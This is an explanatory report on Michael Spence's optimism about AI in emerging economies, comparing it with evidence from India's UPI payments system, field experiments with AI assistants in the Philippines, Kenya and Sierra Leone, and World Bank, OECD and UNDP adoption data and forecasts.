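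UPI differs from the Chinese systems in that a quasi-public body runs it and many companies build on it. A company that runs a payment app and keeps the records to itself has an advantage over other lenders, and can charge borrowers more. In India, a loan applicant can tell her bank to send her payment history to several lenders at once. Spence had this in mind when, in *Emerging economies optimistically embracing AI* (2025), he offered UPI as a model for sharing data securely and with permission.

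Spence's description combines several systems, and a country that copied only the payment app would miss much of what he admires. UPI moves the money. In 2018 the central bank enabled standard connections for sharing data between institutions, and regulated companies called account aggregators handle customers' consent, as *India's Approach to Open Banking* (2021) explains. Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, cut the cost of signing up a bank customer from $15–23 to $0.15–0.50.

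*Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on consumer loans by comparing postcodes where banks that joined UPI early had held a large share of deposits with those where they had held a small share. Credit rose by about 15 percent in the first group relative to its earlier level, without a rise in defaults. The effect was stronger where banks had adopted the data connections and where mobile internet was cheap. Another version of the study, *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access*, reported that banks lent mainly to people with good credit records and that only financial technology companies reached first-time borrowers.

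More lending does not necessarily raise incomes. In *Financial Inclusion as a Path to Equality* (2026), Alok and Ghosh wrote that nobody has systematic data on how the new borrowers use their loans. Annualised interest rates on small, short-term loans can exceed 36 percent, and in some districts the average borrower's number of active loans rose from 1.2 to 2.8 between 2019 and 2023. These warnings are more persuasive because Ghosh sits on the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council and has little reason to disparage the system.

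Alok and Ghosh also warned that people may invent transactions to look creditworthy. In Spence's theory of signalling, a signal is informative only if it is easier for good candidates to produce than for bad ones. A payment history therefore loses its value to lenders if unreliable borrowers can easily fake one.

Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, provides further evidence on whether digital payments expand credit. *Financial Technologies, Labor Markets, and Wage Inequality* (2026) found that Pix raised wages in small establishments, mainly by making transactions cheaper, but detected no overall rise in business lending. The study could not rule out changes in who borrowed or on what terms. Payment records can widen access to credit, as they did in India, but only if lenders can obtain them and are willing to use them.

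In Delhi in February 2024, Spence called India's digital financial system the best designed in the world and said he hoped much of the developing world would adopt it (CSEP, *Conversation with Michael Spence*, 2024). He expected such technologies to help spread the benefits of growth, but called it "an open question" whether they would generate much growth themselves.

### Directing AI or leaving it to companies

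Spence saw a similar public role in China's approach to AI. In his December 2025 column, he wrote that the Chinese government had asked large technology companies to build open-weight models and to develop uses for AI in sectors such as health care, self-driving vehicles, logistics and green technology. The government also sponsored competitions and conferences for developers. The US government, by contrast, left the spread of AI largely to companies, many of which were concentrating on more powerful models.

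Spence cited China's industrial robots as evidence that its efforts had paid off. The country accounted for 54 percent of the robots installed worldwide in 2024 and had just over two million in place, almost half the world's total. This is partly because China produces over 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods. Rising wages and an ageing workforce also give its factories a reason to automate, which may help explain why its share of new robots is well above its share of manufacturing. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figures are weak evidence that state direction has brought AI into hospitals or building sites, the kind of lagging sectors that worried Spence most.

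Spence returned to the subject at a finance forum in Chengdu in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *Nobel laureate hails China's AI application in economy* (2026), he praised China's systematic efforts to use AI across industries and thought not every country could do the same. Xinhua is a state news agency and mostly paraphrased him, so his exact emphasis is uncertain, but the remarks match his December column. But if few governments can do what China has done, its approach is harder for poorer countries to copy than India's payment system.

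Spence also thought governments should do more than help people use other countries' models. In Delhi he had recommended that India build a cloud computing system powerful enough to train large models. But he said that for a country with an income of about $3,000 per person, chasing the frontier in several expensive technologies at once would be "just nuts".

### Whether AI will spread like payments

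Like mobile payments, AI can reach people through a phone they already own and serve places that have few banks or doctors. It can also reduce the skill needed to use other technologies, as handwriting recognition did for the sellers in Shaji. A farmer who can't read may be able to ask a model questions aloud.

One difference is that someone who sends money soon learns whether it arrived, while someone who asks for medical advice may not know whether the answer is right. Spence's example in Delhi was software that checks a photograph of a patient's skin for signs of cancer. He acknowledged that it makes mistakes, and thought it most useful for telling people who live far from a dermatologist when to make the trip. Patients need little skill to use the software, but they still need a doctor they can travel to.

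Payments also spread partly because each new user makes the system more useful to everyone else. A shop has more reason to accept UPI when its customers have it, whereas a student gains little from a stranger's use of an AI tutor. India's system also got an unusual push in November 2016, when the government cancelled 86 percent of the cash in circulation overnight. By the end of 2017, UPI transactions had grown by 900 percent. A comparable shock is unlikely to push people towards AI.

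The gap is wider for firms. A shop can put a payment code on the counter and otherwise carry on as before, while a company that wants AI to manage its stock or schedule its staff may have to reorganise its records and its work. The skills Spence listed for spreading AI also go far beyond those needed to use M-Pesa.

Digital payments supply some of the data that AI needs, but mainly for uses such as lending. A clinic's AI system would need patient records, which somebody still has to collect.

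## Experiments and usage data from developing economies

Spence repeatedly uses the inexperienced customer-service agent as an example of AI teaching someone a job. The best-known evidence for this is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Most of the agents they studied worked in the Philippines, so the study is also evidence from a developing economy.

### Who gains most from AI's help

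The agents answered technical questions by chat for customers of an American software company. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it could pass their methods on to new staff.

*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how the company introduced the assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Those with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour, and novices and less skilled agents resolved 34 percent more. The most skilled gained little, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that puts the sample at 5,179 agents. The World Bank lists the study as a randomised trial with a 15 percent gain,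 but a staged rollout is somewhat weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the company decided who got the assistant first.

The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Later models are far more capable, so their suggestions should be better, but they also make it easier for a company to do without the agent.

A more recent field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), had more mixed results. With an AI assistant, chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but just as many came back within three days, so the service wasn't solving more problems. The assistant also disrupted the work of the best agents. If AI slows the best agents down, the gap between strong and weak staff narrows without anyone learning more.

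Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly chose which of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs would receive a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp, and followed them for five months. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they detected no average effect on revenues or profits. The adviser made businesses that had been doing badly do nearly 10 percent worse, while stronger ones may have done over 15 percent better. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 2.5 percent, which is hard to distinguish from small firms' ordinary ups and downs.

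Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to the World Bank, the weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business. For example, a shop owner short of cash might spend what is left on advertising.

The third experiment, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned maths classes either to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons or to carry on as usual. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or almost twice the estimate.

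Google and Fab AI equate this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That implies pupils there normally advance by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, so the gain equals that many years partly because they learn so little in each one.

Stronger pupils gained most. The gain rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting level. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one below it only about 0.06. The researchers suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills hold weaker pupils back.

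In the trial, teachers planned every lesson, pupils worked in pairs on shared devices, and a monitor at each school kept the devices charged and working. A school that received only access to Gemini might see a much smaller gain.

These experiments make it harder to claim that AI generally helps the less skilled most, though they don't overturn the customer-service result. A call-centre agent receives suggested answers based on what has worked before. The Kenyan owner has to judge which advice fits her business, and the pupil has to read the tutor's questions and know enough maths to respond. AI probably narrows gaps when it supplies the skill that people lack, and widens them when they need that skill to use it well. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it fits Björkegren's point about complements.

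"Less skilled" also meant something different in each place. Even the weakest agent in the Philippines had passed a hiring process and had a reliable computer and a manager. Many of the people Spence hopes AI will reach have no reliable computer and no manager.

### Whether the jobs survive

The number of agents a company employs depends on how much work it has as well as how productive they are. If each agent handles 15 percent more questions and the number of questions stays the same, the company needs about 13 percent fewer agents (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87). To keep them all, it needs 15 percent more work, which could come from customers asking more questions or from the company moving more of its service work to cheaper countries.

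Large American companies have cut thousands of customer-support jobs at home. But employment in Philippine call centres nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million workers, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

Estimates of the Philippine industry's size vary, and the World Bank puts outsourcing employment there at only about 1.3 million. Most of the growth years also came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so the doubling is weak evidence about how AI affects these jobs.

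Employment can grow in the Philippines while it shrinks in the United States if companies cut staff at home and send more of the remaining work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI lowers language barriers. An earlier translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. But this growth lasts only while companies have work left to move and still want people to do it.

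Other evidence on outsourcing is mixed. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025 on one large freelance platform, but it also cites studies that found AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. In India and China, entry-level workers were hit hardest. This complicates Spence's example of an assistant that trains beginners quickly, because the assistant is of little use to beginners who can't get hired.

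The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate only 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make another 16.2 percent more productive. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2 percent. But the exposed jobs in developing economies can account for a disproportionate share of growth. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs and 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

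### From optimism to productivity

Spence has cited a survey from the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* as evidence of optimism about AI in emerging economies. In countries with low and medium levels of human development, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to make them more productive. Two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year.

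Businesses are hopeful too. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. Firms in the six developing countries thought AI would most likely raise their productivity by 11 percent over three years, while American firms expected 7 percent. This optimism may encourage people to try AI, but it's a poor guide to how much they will gain, since the more optimistic firms were using it less.

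About 2.2 billion people remain offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). People with a connection also need to be able to read a chatbot's answers, and in Sub-Saharan Africa 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Voice calls can get round this problem for some uses. Reliability also matters. When a health programme in Mali made its workers' mobile app more dependable, they became more than twice as likely to complete their minimum number of home visits.

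UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. But a smaller share of people use AI there than elsewhere. If developing countries have about 6.8 billion people and the rest of the world about 1.4 billion, the shares are roughly 12 percent and 26 percent. In many of the poorest countries, the share is close to 5 percent.

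The gap in ChatGPT use is even wider. By April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used it, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries did. Among middle-income countries, the share was 5.8 percent in the richer group and 4.7 percent in the poorer one. The World Bank warns that the 5.8 percent figure is too low because its data miss much of China's traffic. An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, but the share of jobs suited to AI was only about three times as high. The kind of work people do therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

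The World Bank's 2026 survey shows how the gap between firms grows as the uses become more demanding.

| Firms surveyed | Chatbots, United States | Chatbots, six developing countries | AI agents or automated processes, United States | AI agents or automated processes, six developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% | 42% | 14% |
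| All | 34% | 20% | 24% | 10% |

Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American firms in using chatbots. Larger American firms, however, are three times as likely as larger firms in those countries to use AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, or to automate a process with AI. These are the uses that require a company to reorganise its work, and Spence expects much of the productivity gain to come from such changes.

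The survey also leaves out the smallest businesses and informal ones. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. The table therefore probably overstates how far AI has spread through these economies.

Using AI also does not necessarily make a business more productive, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs found. The World Bank reports that in China, the largest gains went to firms that were already highly productive and operated in regions with good digital infrastructure and competitive markets. Across the six surveyed developing countries, firms with better management and a record of innovation were more likely to adopt AI. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore overstate AI's effect by including advantages these firms already had.

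### What the World Bank, the OECD and the UNDP expect

The World Bank's view is closest to Spence's. Its *World Development Report 2026* argues for "small AI", low-cost tools that work where electricity, internet access and devices are scarce. Some use a small model that runs offline on a phone. Others let people with basic phones reach a large model by text message or voice call.

Small models have become much more useful. In 2022, a model needed about 540 billion parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to match the first ChatGPT. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, could match it.

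The World Bank describes an app called Nuru that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, works offline and has been more accurate than agricultural advisers. It also cites Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana that reaches pupils by text message for about $5 each. A randomised trial found that using Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced gains equal to nearly a year of learning, which suggests that a tutor can be useful without a tablet for every pupil.

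Small AI has limits, however. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a medical assistant trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests. Developers can fix such problems by adapting the tools, but the people who need them often can't pay for that work. The World Bank therefore wants governments to fund tools that the market won't supply.

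Governments also have little evidence about which pilot projects using AI in health care work well, though many may. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

Like Spence, the World Bank favors adapting AI models over building them, but it is less optimistic than Spence, who thinks rich countries need not gain more from AI than developing ones. At current adoption rates, it expects productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those in developing economies, and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to adoption.

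In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing economies as a group would keep catching up, but more slowly, because their lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Adoption accounts for two-thirds of the difference in gains, so this forecast also supports Spence's emphasis on spreading the technology.

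The OECD paper by Chaar and colleagues explains why a country can gain little from tools that work well. A country's gain depends on how much AI improves each task, how many tasks it can help with and how many people and firms adopt it. Suppose AI improves a task by 20 percent everywhere. If it can help with 30 percent of a rich country's work and 40 percent of potential users adopt it, output rises by about 2.4 percent (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40). In a poorer country where those shares are 15 and 10 percent, output rises by only 0.3 percent.

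Chaar and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI improves individual tasks less in poorer countries. They expect lower adoption and fewer suitable tasks to outweigh advantages such as a young workforce and knowledge from abroad. They see earlier leapfrogging as limited grounds for optimism, because it happened in communications but not in advanced automation of production. They agree with Spence that governments can do most in the short run by helping people and firms adopt AI, through better power supplies, connectivity, skills and finance. But they consider access to frontier models necessary for adoption, whereas the World Bank thinks many useful tools don't need them.

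The UNDP gave the strongest warning, saying in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that unmanaged AI could widen gaps between countries in economic performance, people's capabilities and government, because countries start from such different positions. Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, went further, saying that after 50 years of convergence AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Arise News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between developed and developing countries*.

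Spence and the UNDP agree that the outcome depends on policy. They differ in what they expect without it, partly because they have different countries in mind. Spence is optimistic mainly about emerging economies that already have reasonable power and internet access, while the UNDP gives more weight to countries that don't. The usage figures support both views, since AI has spread quickly through many middle-income countries but has barely reached many of the poorest ones.
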